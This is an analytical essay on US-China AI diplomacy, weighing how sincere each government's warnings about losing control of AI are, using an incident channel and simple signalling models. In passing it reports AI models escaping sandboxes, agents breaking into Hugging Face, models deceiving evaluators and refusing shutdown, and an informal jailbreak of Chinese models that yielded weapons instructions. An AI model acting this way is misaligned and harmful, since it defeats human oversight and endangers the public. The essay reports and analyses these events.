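A channel for reporting incidents is harder to exploit than an exchange of warnings if each government reports on its own models. A minister who wants to slow a rival loses nothing by warning about the rival's systems. To feign fear through the channel, the minister would have to invent an accident at home, with a date, a model and often a victim who could contradict the story. The report would also embarrass the government and the company involved, although a government that wanted to look powerful might not mind admitting that its models were hard to contain.

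The channel does much less to prevent feigned confidence, because a government can choose not to report. A government could also order an attack and use the channel to call it an accident, so such a report would not show that the attack was unintended. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, pointed out that if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it was unclear how either government could assure the other that the attack was not deliberate.

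A government's help in ending the intrusion would convince the victim more than its explanation would. Suppose the victim thinks accident and attack equally likely, and expects a government whose agents had escaped to hand over the means of shutting them down 80% of the time, but an attacker to do so only 10% of the time. If the government hands them over, the victim's estimate of the probability of an accident rises to 89%. An attacker that already had what it wanted could give the same help, so help is stronger evidence when it comes quickly.

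Governments can also report only the incidents they know about. Triolo said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Kimi K3's escape from its sandbox became public because a British government institute was running the test. If the model had done the same in Moonshot's own laboratory, Washington would have heard through the channel only if Moonshot had told Beijing and Beijing had decided to pass it on.

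## How sincere are China's warnings?

Whether Beijing would tell Washington that a Chinese model had escaped depends partly on how much China's leaders fear losing control of AI. Their public record fits three explanations. They may sincerely fear this and say so. They may profess the fear because it helps China lead the writing of international AI rules and argue against American chip controls. Or they may worry mainly about disorder at home and hostile uses of AI, and describe those worries in words that foreigners associate with loss of control.

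### Xi, the standards committee and the Party journal

Xi Jinping's words carry the most authority. Speaking at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he called for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" and compared it to a *qianlima*, the swift horse of Chinese legend, which should "run both fast and steadily". He also asked, "When machines begin to think, how should humans get along with them?" That month he also said that AI should always remain under human control.

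Chinese commentators interpreted the speech in different ways. Two days later *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (求是网, 2026), a commentary on the website of the Party journal *Qiushi*, gave biased algorithms, narrow information diets and the misuse of personal data as examples of things that could make the horse stumble. Then OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and on 24 July the same website published Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), which cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that people lose control of AI completely. Zhong concluded that more and more people considered the risk real, but that the answer was certainly not to refuse to develop AI. He blamed the break-in on America's lack of attention to safety.

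The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 followed on 14 September. A national cybersecurity standards committee wrote it under the internet regulator's guidance, according to the regulator's announcement, 网信中国's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework covers recursive self-improvement. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean report, says it also discusses real cases of models that deceived their evaluators and refused orders to shut down. An appendix recommends that developers give each AI agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and that a person approve any high-risk operation.

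The strongest warning appeared in *Qiushi* on 16 November, in Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the challenges of governing AI globally. Qing Yuan wrote that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion" (*zhineng baofa*), AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even pose "major safety risks that threaten human survival". The warning follows a passage on faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The byline gives no job title, and Party journals often publish their own staff under pen names.

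Chinese scientists go further than any of these texts. At a forum in Beijing in July, Zeng Yi of Renmin University said there had always been a risk of AI replacing people and driving them extinct (观察者网, *“AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在”*, 2026). The warnings become milder as the speaker's authority rises, from Zeng to *Qiushi* to Xi. Heads of state usually speak more cautiously than scientists, so this is only weak evidence that Xi is less afraid than Zeng.

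### The case for sincerity

Some Chinese scientists were worried about AI before their government had much to gain from expressing the same concern. Singer and colleagues trace the concern to a small group in the late 2010s, years before diplomats took it up at the Bletchley summit. Some of those who share it now have a route to the leadership. The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in 2025 to represent the country abroad, brings together Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups inside the industry ministry. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet.

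Academics in China often carry policy ideas to senior leaders, and Singer and colleagues thought a 2025 speech by Xi might reflect the association's influence. Some of its members also test models for catastrophic risks, such as by checking whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals, though the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. This is strong evidence that people who fear AI catastrophe can reach China's leaders, but much weaker evidence that the leaders agree with them. In 1954, Khrushchev received a frank paper from his own physicists and probably helped to suppress it.

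The choice of audience is also moderate evidence of real concern, because a government that only wanted to impress foreigners had no need to alarm its own officials. On 9 January 2026 People's Daily's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) presented a conversation about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, between Zeng and one of the newspaper's commentators. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) did not offer it to foreigners in English until February. Its headline ended "Better slow than sorry". Soviet propagandists, by contrast, told foreigners far more about nuclear winter than they told their own citizens. The Chinese evidence would be stronger if the editors did not know how closely foreign analysts read the Party press.

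Official warnings have also become more concrete as the evidence has grown. The first framework, in 2024, mentioned an extreme scenario in which AI became self-aware and escaped human control, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. A year later, according to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the regulator's website that version 2.0 was meant to protect "the long-term survival of humanity". Version 3.0 could draw on actual incidents. A worried government would have revised its warnings this way, but so would a diligent committee reading foreign research.

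The committee has published every version in September, and the later two during the country's annual cybersecurity week. Version 3.0 came out shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, but the usual September schedule explains the timing well enough.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many more encouraging statements. MIRI is an American research institute that believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone and wants governments to stop anyone from building it. The collection is a good place to find Chinese warnings, but because it is a list of promising signs, it leaves out the official texts that ignore the danger, which an observer also needs to know about.

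### What Beijing gains by sounding worried

China's government wanted to lead the world in AI well before it warned of the technology's dangers. Alex Colville of China Media Project, a group that studies the Chinese media, notes that the government's 2017 AI plan named a stronger international position as the main benefit of AI, ahead of security and economic growth. He also quotes an expert whose commentary accompanied version 2.0 of the safety framework. The expert expected the framework to "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so prepare the way for Chinese AI to expand globally.

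That commentary is good evidence of a strategic motive, because an insider wrote it to explain the document. But it is not good evidence that the fear is false, since a government can fear AI catastrophe and also hope to gain from warning about it.

Warnings about loss of control suit China's diplomacy because a danger that crosses borders strengthens the case for international institutions. China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in 2026, and Qing Yuan praised it as a response to calls from developing countries. Beijing has also promised those countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. On 15 September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun urged governments to strengthen safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He added that no single country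 or company could find a solution alone and that the United Nations should play the main role.

The framework's treatment of chips is harder to reconcile with fear. OhmyNews reports that clause 2.1.4(c) of version 3.0 counts supply cuts caused by other countries' export controls among AI's inherent safety risks. An appendix on trustworthy AI includes a right not to be forced to take sides. Advanced chips let laboratories train more powerful models, so a committee afraid of losing control of those models would have little reason to count a chip shortage as a danger. The clause is strong evidence that somebody used the framework to advance a trade grievance, but much weaker evidence of why the committee included the risk of models deceiving their evaluators, since different members may have written the two passages.

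There is fairly strong evidence, however, against one version of the strategic account, in which Beijing exaggerates its fear of AI to stop American laboratories. A state doing this should be pleased when its rival offers to slow down, but when Amodei proposed pacing AI development in September 2026, Chinese state newspapers attacked him. His proposal included tighter chip controls, but Beijing could have rejected those and praised the rest. In late November, Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* mocked an American essay that predicted a Chinese panic over AI, and described Americans as stuck in a debate over whether to "arbitrarily slow AI development". These reactions are still quite consistent with a wish for influence over international rules.

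Colville also argues that Chinese models are not very safe. He and his colleagues used a simple trick, which OpenAI had long since blocked, to get DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to give instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and explosives. It took them about five minutes, whereas the British AI Security Institute needed up to seven hours to break some of the models it tested. He adds that, according to DeepSeek's own technical papers, users could get round its model's safeguards up to three times as often as those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. He asks why a country so fixed on regulation lags on something so basic.

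His tests were informal, used models from 2025, and measured how easily people can misuse a model, which has little to do with whether it might escape. But they suggest that regulators who checked chatbots closely for forbidden political content gave lower priority to blocking weapons instructions, which is moderate evidence about what the regulators fear most.

Colville also predicted that Beijing could not reverse its support for open models, because Xi had promised to deepen open-source cooperation. This prediction has held up less well, since the export controls drafted in October 2026 would restrict the strongest open models.

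### Fear of disorder in the vocabulary of safety

China's security officials are plainly afraid of something. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, who named American models as threats in September, set out six AI risks in the same article, published in a magazine on internet policy. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* gives the list:

1. hostile forces using deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and undermine the political system
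2. automated cyberattacks
3. leaks of secrets through foreign AI products
4. foreign monopolies and technology controls
5. strain on laws and public administration
6. AI in warfare

The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026) describes the spy chief's article as a warning about an immediate risk to the Communist Party's hold on power. It does not mention AI that acts against its makers' intentions.

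In late November, Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a research institute linked to the intelligence services, published a similar article on the front page of *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Party's school for senior officials. According to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), Fu warned that deepfakes, biased algorithms and the manipulation of opinion could weaken social trust and disturb the state's decisions. He urged officials to prepare for worst cases, but he also proposed using AI to detect threats across the country in real time, which someone who feared losing control of AI might hesitate to do.

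The four texts share some dangers and differ on others.

| Text | AI escaping control | Disorder or hostile use | Foreign technology controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 3.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chen's six risks | No | Yes, listed first | Yes |
| *Qiushi* essay | Yes, in one sentence | Yes | Yes |
| Fu's article | No | Yes | Yes |

All four criticize foreign controls and raise concerns about hostile use, but only two mention loss of control, the danger that most alarms American researchers. If the leadership had made it a priority, the minister responsible for state security would probably have included it. The omission is fairly strong evidence that the security services, at least, are worried about other things. It may be weaker evidence about the regulator or the science ministry.

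The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that highly capable AI might escape human control, but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. This is the most direct evidence for the view that officials fear other things more, since the think tank had nothing to gain abroad by playing the danger down. However, the think tank set this priority before the Hugging Face break-in, and such an incident might change its judgment that loss of control is unlikely soon.

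Chinese terms for AI safety can be mistaken for expressions of fear about runaway machines. *Anquan* means both safety and security, so an official's "AI safety" may include censorship and counter-espionage. Xi used the word *kekong*, "controllable", in Shanghai, but officials also use it in the phrase "independent and controllable" for technology that foreigners cannot cut off. Yang Jianlei (2026) used the phrase in that sense in June in *Hongqi Wengao*, a Party theory periodical. Yang also argued that AI has no will of its own, so popular panic about machines replacing humans is a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic mistakes. Even when translated as "under control", *kekong* does not necessarily express a fear of runaway machines. Xi's other phrase, about AI remaining under human control, is much less ambiguous.

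Many Chinese officials may also have been sincere about both sets of worries. Carnegie Endowment researchers (2025) judged that version 2.0 of the framework added new dangers alongside the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content. Jobs are another concern. Chen Deli of DeepSeek said that AI might eliminate most jobs within 10 to 20 years and shake society to its foundations, according to *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026), an opinion column in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

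A China that mainly fears disorder is little more reassuring to an American government deciding whether to slow down than a China that is pretending. In the two-state model, a leadership that censors chatbots strictly but puts *p* at 0.05 still races whatever its rival does. Fear of disorder could still support narrower agreements, because neither government wants criminals to use AI against its power stations.

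### The argument over one sentence in *Qiushi*

Specialists disagree about how much the November essay shows. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called its language the strongest in so authoritative an outlet, according to jacquesthibs, who collected American and Chinese reactions. On that view, the outlet matters more than the idea. Wang had written about human survival on the regulator's website a year earlier, but as a researcher, while officials look to *Qiushi* for the Party's approved opinions.

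Sceptics raise three objections. The essay may express the journal's view rather than a change of policy. It does not call for slowing down. And some Chinese readers take *zhineng baofa* more loosely to mean an "intelligence burst", a rapid spread of capable AI, rather than machines that keep improving themselves.

The translation matters least, because in either sense Qing Yuan's sentence describes AI developing unexpected goals and threatening human survival. Elsewhere the essay describes advanced agents as already showing signs of continuous self-evolution, which favours the stronger translation. The missing call for a slowdown matters more, but Chinese leaders who feared AI might not propose one either if they expected America to continue developing it.

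The most serious doubt comes from the essay's purpose. Its subject is global governance, and it blames unnamed countries for repeated export controls and for small clubs that bypass the United Nations. A writer who wants to prove that no country can cope alone has a reason to list every available danger. But the essay had already mentioned deepfakes and attacks on water systems in several countries, which were enough for that argument. It did not need the warning about survival, which was also slightly awkward because another Party periodical had dismissed the panic about machines replacing humans only five months earlier.

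The publication date is weak evidence for either side. The essay appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, but *Qiushi* comes out twice a month on a fixed schedule. The editors could still have chosen to run the essay in that issue.

In the two-state model, the disagreement is about the ratio between the chance that frightened leaders would let the *Qiushi* sentence appear and the chance that unworried ones would. Suppose a frightened American government thinks there is a 20% chance that China's leaders are frightened too, and would slow if that figure reached 27%. The sentence would be enough if the ratio were about one and a half. Someone who thinks that the Party vets every word of its main journal, and that doctrine favours optimism, would put the ratio higher. Someone who thinks that essays on global governance routinely borrow foreign warnings would put it close to one.

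The first view seems somewhat more persuasive, since the warning went further than the argument required. But the sentence should move an observer only slightly beyond one and a half, because it is still cheap talk. Two weeks later the state-owned Global Times ridiculed the idea of a Chinese panic, so the essay probably did not announce a new official line.

In September, Yu Yongjie's *最该被恐惧的，是手握“致命武器”的人* (2026), a column in the *Beijing Youth Daily*, described anxiety about AI as high in the West and low in the East. Yu argued that this was because American companies control their government, while in China the state will correct any force that harms the public. Yu acknowledged that some models had broken out and attacked other systems, but blamed the people who built them. The column reassures a domestic audience, and a frightened government might want that as much as an unworried one would.

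### Costs and industrial plans

A government that fears losing control of AI should be willing to give something up, but China has so far given up little for that reason. Its binding rules cover services that the public can use, but not laboratories. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, held safety assessments in June and July 2026, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says that companies were invited to register and would receive certificates. A company that passes can show its certificate to customers, so an unworried government could offer such tests just as easily.

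Officials describe the new framework in similar terms. In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of a state cyberspace institute says that supervised trial schemes leave AI innovators room to make and correct mistakes. OhmyNews reports that the framework lets participants in these schemes escape liability under certain conditions. Wang Zhiwei, of a technical centre of the internet regulator, admitted in the CCTV report that China still lacked regular professional testing of whether models' safety guardrails worked. His admission is slight evidence of sincerity, because officials who only wanted to look responsible would have had no reason to volunteer it. But the lack of regular testing is moderate evidence that fear of losing control of AI does not yet govern decisions.

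Foreign sceptics most often cite China's industrial targets, but these are only weak evidence against its sincerity. The government's "AI Plus" plan aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Colville expects provincial officials to pursue the 2027 target at the expense of safety, as they ignored environmental rules during earlier economic booms. He may be right about accidents, but a factory that installs an existing model to inspect its products adds very little to the risk that a much more powerful one will escape. Somebody who feared superintelligence could therefore consistently support the plan.

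Work on the most advanced models is a better test of sincerity. Yu Xiaohui (2026), the president of CAICT, wrote in *Qiushi* in May that faster development of new-generation AI was a strategic question for China, and cited Xi's instructions. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The framework lists this process as a danger, but there is no sign that a Chinese regulator has objected to either company's plans. Officials may be waiting until there is a dangerous system to regulate. Still, the apparent lack of objection is fairly strong evidence that those who wrote the framework do not decide what the laboratories may build.

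Enforcing Gao Wen's proposed rule for systems that can change their own goals could provide evidence that China's warnings are sincere. Sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, a Russian report, quotes him as saying that development matters most, but his rule might still cover a model that trains itself. If the government adopted the rule and made Zhipu prove that its model was safe before training it, a Chinese company would lose time in the race because of the danger that *Qiushi* described. Neither diplomacy nor censorship would give Beijing much reason to impose that delay on a model that had not left the laboratory.

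## How sincere are American statements?

China's official warnings about AI have grown more specific since 2024, while the American position has swung back and forth. President Biden's officials warned of catastrophe and cut China off from advanced chips. President Trump's officials mocked such warnings for almost two years. Then, in November 2026, Trump returned from a meeting with Xi and said the two countries would build guardrails together.

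### Warnings and chip controls under Biden

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. The order's definition of a dangerous model covered systems able to evade "human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Two days later, in London, Vice President Kamala Harris said that AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons "could endanger the very existence of humanity".

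The same administration was working to hold China back. In October 2022 it restricted Chinese access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and it tightened the rules two weeks before Biden signed his order. Three weeks before the first controls, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

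Transformer attributes the controls partly to a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental work, would permanently dominate the others. Citing WIRED, it traces much of the groundwork to a few people who moved between a Georgetown research centre and the White House, including Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to human survival at Oxford, and Tarun Chhabra, who later testified to the Senate for Anthropic. Matheny's earlier career is fairly good evidence that some of the fear was real, because he held it before there was a chip policy it could help justify. It also gives a suspicious reader in Beijing grounds to think that the same people produced the warnings and the controls.

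Officials stressed different dangers to different listeners. Harris spoke on the day foreign governments gathered at Bletchley. Axios reported in January 2025 that "every background conversation" with Biden's senior staff came back to China. Officials who speak anonymously still expect journalists to print what they say, so these remarks are only slightly better evidence than speeches. Biden raised both concerns in his farewell address that month. He warned that AI without safeguards could threaten Americans' rights and way of life, and he said that America, not China, must lead the world in developing it.

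### From Paris to "never stifle"

Vance told the Paris summit on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about opportunity, and that "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." But he also promised to keep adversaries from acquiring AI that could threaten Americans, so he was not dismissing every danger. Transformer quotes a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, who called the idea of imminent general intelligence "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened with a race for "global dominance". It later acknowledged that engineers poorly understand how advanced models work and called for research on controlling them, partly because the armed forces cannot rely on unpredictable systems.

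The escapes of summer 2026 did not change Trump's public position on AI. On 24 September, the main day of Xi's visit to Washington, Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quoted him as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is", which he said was China's position too. During the same visit, the two governments agreed to set up their incident channel. On 26 September, he likened fears of AI to "hoaxes" such as global warming. He also refused to combine efforts with China, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), a repost from Al Jazeera.

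On 29 September Trump unveiled a government chatbot and said, "I will never stifle the growth of a technology" that he expected to outdo the industrial revolution. Asked about working with China, he replied, "Why would I want to do anything?" Mint reported both remarks in *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. He also predicted "a winner and a loser" and probably no second place.

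A few hours later he and senior figures from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mint's *Trump tells AI giants to 'self-police'* lists its four layers: controls inside each company, an internal team to run them, independent outside auditors, and a board committee to receive their reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning no court could enforce it. The signatories left open the possibility of turning its steps into law later. According to The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026), Musk said the companies had agreed to grade each other's homework, and Zuckerberg said the aim was to assure customers that AI works as intended. Neither man described the accord as a message to China.

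An unworried government could have signed this accord as easily as a frightened one, because it forbids no training run and carries no penalty. Officials later made compliance somewhat easier to check. On 3 December they met the companies and set deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. Each company is to hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and by 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its controls and aim to hold its first board review. By the end of the year the companies are also to announce how they will "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", so that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways, which comes close to describing loss of control. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company hired an auditor, though perhaps not what the auditor found.

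### "Joint guardrails"

On Monday 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. It required licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempted companies with American headquarters. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule took effect on Thursday, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures. Trump had put off tougher limits, saying, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there."

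In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asked that AI remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The next day, back at the White House, Trump told reporters that Xi liked his term "super intelligence". "Problem is, it may be too super," he added, as quoted by KJZZ, and he said the two of them would therefore create joint guardrails. A president can consistently reject worldwide rules and accept a deal between two countries, but in September Trump had ruled out guardrails of any kind.

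The accompanying military pledge was also vague. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but other accounts of Bessent's remarks limit the pledge to major operations. A week later, neither government had explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

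### Belief, pretence or indifference

Trump's confidence could be sincere, or he might be hiding fear to avoid encouraging a rival. He might also have no settled view of the danger and say whatever suits the occasion.

If the American government is hiding fear of AI, its less visible actions should show signs of it, and some do. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August 2026 that officials were withholding their rules for the most advanced models. The following month, a coalition of groups asked the White House to release the text, which they called "a mechanism to review frontier AI models", arguing that Congress needed it to write legislation (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). While Trump was telling the public that AI needed no guardrails, his staff had a procedure for reviewing models, and lawmakers were working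 without full access to it. A government that wanted to look frightened would have published the procedure. Keeping it private suggests concern more than show, although companies may have wanted secrecy for commercial reasons.

The visible restrictions suggest that American officials were more worried about hostile people using AI than about losing control of it. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, it left Americans free to use them and the company free to train their successors. The federal testing centre likewise concentrates on cyberattacks and weapons. Officials who feared losing control of the systems themselves would also worry about the laboratory, and would want some power to stop a training run. The accord's alignment clause suggests some of this concern, but it leaves the decision to the companies.

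Feigned confidence is therefore a poor explanation of the president's own words. His agencies act on fears he does not mention, but mostly not on the one he mocks. His stated reason for refusing to cooperate, that America is ahead, also sounds like an unafraid leader's reason. In the two-state model, suppose a state has three chances in four of winning. If it is frightened, a joint slowdown gives it 75 and a race gives it −37.5, so its lead is a reason to want the slowdown more. If it is unafraid, a joint slowdown still gives it 75 and a race gives it 56.25, but it would rather race alone for 84. However, Trump may have been objecting only to sharing technology when he refused to "open it up", and a frightened leader could share none and still agree to slow down.

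Indifference fits the shifts better. Hindustan Times' column *The Jensen Huang Panic* claims that Trump "invents China policy daily" and cares little whether intelligence is true if he thinks someone is using it to control him. That description is hostile and exaggerated, but it suggests why test results might not move him when they come from people who want a slowdown. iDNES.cz's Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) says simply that he does not share the fears. An indifferent president and an unworried one would say many of the same things, and would differ mainly in how easily a new adviser, or Xi, could change their minds.

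Domestic politics explains part of the record. Before the midterm elections, voters in both parties were turning against data centres and pressing lawmakers to slow AI. Trump would have sounded worried if he had been chasing those voters, so his confidence that autumn was not simply a bid for votes. It suited an economy that relied on AI investment, and it matched the advice of David Sacks and Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms offered to the executives as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A president hiding bad news might ask for optimism, but so would one with no bad news, to keep investors and customers calm.

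The president turned towards guardrails after his party lost both houses of Congress, and after a series of technical outages that led him to replace the White House cyber director. Either could have influenced him. But at the same press conference he kept urging communities to accept data centres, the issue on which voters had most clearly rebuked him, which counts against the idea that he was just following the election result. He may have learned something from the outages, or he may have wanted an achievement to announce after a trip that had produced few. James Chen, a Taiwanese scholar of diplomacy, thought the president "desperately needed a win", according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

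### One policy or two fears

Some Chinese commentators see American warnings and export controls as a single policy, with talk of catastrophe as the excuse for holding China back. The timing of the warnings and controls under Biden lends this view some support, and Trump linked the two subjects in November 2026. At the press conference where he announced guardrails, he suggested that exporting advanced chips had been "destructive" because it let other countries catch up (TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*).

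The American reply is that a state can fear both that advanced AI may escape its makers and that it would be disastrous if the Chinese government controlled it. Such a state would want to slow China in any case, and would want a lead large enough to leave time for caution at home. These positions are consistent, and Chinese leaders ask foreigners to accept a similar combination when they warn about AI while subsidising it.

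The reply shows that the fear may be real, but it gives Beijing no reason to believe so, because controls also appeal to a government without that fear. Suppose that in the two-state model both states keep racing and controls raise the sender's chance of winning from one in two to three in four.

| Sender | Payoff without controls | Payoff with controls | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unafraid (*p* = 0.05) | 32.5 | 56.25 | 23.75 |
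| Frightened (*p* = 0.3) | −55 | −37.5 | 17.5 |

The unafraid state gains more from the controls because it sees less chance that a catastrophe will cancel the prize. The controls do cost American chipmakers sales, but this sacrifice doesn't prove good faith, because the unafraid state is more willing to make it. If the lost sales cost the state 20, for example, only the unafraid state would find the controls worthwhile. A rival who sees only the controls should, if anything, think the sender a little less afraid than before.

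The controls also make the accompanying warnings less credible. A government that wants Congress to pass restrictions, or wants the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling chipmaking machines to China, has a reason to describe AI as terrifying whether or not it believes this, so its rival discounts the warning. If the controls also cut the rival's chance of winning to one in four, a joint slowdown is worth only 25 to it. It would have to put *p* at about 0.23, compared with 0.16 in an even race, before it preferred a joint slowdown to racing alone.

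A sincerely frightened American government could still distinguish itself from an unafraid one by how it used its lead. If the controls forced China to slow, a frightened state with a three-in-four chance of winning would slow too, for a payoff of 75, because racing alone would give it only 4. An unafraid state would keep racing, for a payoff of 84. American governments have so far looked more like the unafraid state. Biden's order required reports but capped nothing, and Trump promised never to apply the brakes. But China had not been forced to slow, and its best models were only months behind, so the time for the United States to use its lead to slow down had arguably not come.

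The history since 2025 weakens the strong version of the Chinese reading. If fear of catastrophe had been the excuse the controls depended on, they should have collapsed when Washington stopped professing it. Trump's officials dropped the warnings but kept most of the controls, justifying them by rivalry alone. The administration also disagreed about how strict the controls should be. Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favoured selling chips to China, Bessent complained about Lutnick's delays in restricting them, and Trump himself wanted to sell only "older chips" but could accept selling none. He told Fox News that Nvidia's Blackwell chips might go to China in two or three years, once better ones existed. A government following a single hidden plan would probably have settled such questions. Bessent did come close to merging safety with rivalry in a post on X that Transformer quotes.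 He wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". An official who defines safety that way can sincerely call slowing China a safety measure.

### What contradictory statements convey

Under some assumptions, a leader who calls AI fears a hoax in September and AI "too super" in November has told his rival nothing. Suppose a frightened leader sounds alarmed in 60% of his statements about AI and an unworried one in 40%. A rival that thinks there is a 20% chance that the leader is frightened should raise this to 27% after one alarmed statement, which is just enough to make a frightened receiver in the model slow down. One calm statement then returns the estimate to 20%.

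The order of the statements can matter, though. A leader who learns from events will move from calm to alarm as incidents accumulate, so the latest statement deserves extra weight if something happened in between to justify the change. The technical outages may justify it, but Trump was in Shenzhen still warning against regulation one day before he announced guardrails, and little had happened in between except a conversation with Xi. A sceptic in Beijing would conclude that Trump could be talked out of guardrails just as quickly.

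Because nobody has said what the guardrails are, Trump can later describe nearly any arrangement as fulfilling his promise, or let the subject drop. But this vagueness also makes it hard for him to commit himself through public statements, since a public that has heard him on both sides of the question is unlikely to punish him for returning to the first. His Super Intelligence Force leaves both positions open too. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) describes the force's task as assessing risks as well as opportunities, whereas Trump said it would make sure that America kept leading the world. The force's recommendations, due when its 120 days end early in 2027, will be better evidence than either description, provided the government acts on them.

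Contradictory American statements probably do the most damage inside the rival government, where each faction can choose its evidence. Chinese officials who want limits on AI can cite the guardrails and the accord, while those who want to press ahead can cite the chip rule of the same week and the promise never to stifle. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai when the Action Plan appeared in 2025, and one Chinese participant at a meeting there complained that its opening line about dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one remark, relayed secondhand, but it describes a cost that the two-state model leaves out because it treats each state as a single actor. A boast meant for American voters can weaken the people in Beijing who favor the limits that a frightened American would want.

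Some Chinese observers may see an advantage in a president without fixed views. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that Beijing regards Trump as a check on harder-line voices in Washington. A leader who has said both things can change policy without much embarrassment, so an agreement with him is easier to reach, but he could also abandon it more easily.

### Could Trump and Xi slow AI?

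*Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published by the Atlantic Council shortly before the September summit, gives a divided answer, and its full title adds that readers should not rule the two men out. Most specialists who have commented since expect talks about incidents but little that would slow AI laboratories. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. He thought China was close enough to believe it could catch up. That is a reason to expect a race even if both leaders are worried, because neither would think it had lost. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called a conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit". Melanie Sisson of Brookings expected no breakthrough in November but thought a small agreement could support a larger one.

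Those judgments came before Shenzhen. The announcement of joint guardrails went further than Bresnick or Sisson had asked for, at least in words, but it is too early to say whether it went further in substance. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Trump had less room to carry out his promises after the midterms. This may matter less for AI than for tariffs, since many of the Democrats who take over Congress in January want stricter AI rules than he does, though they may not want a bargain with Beijing.

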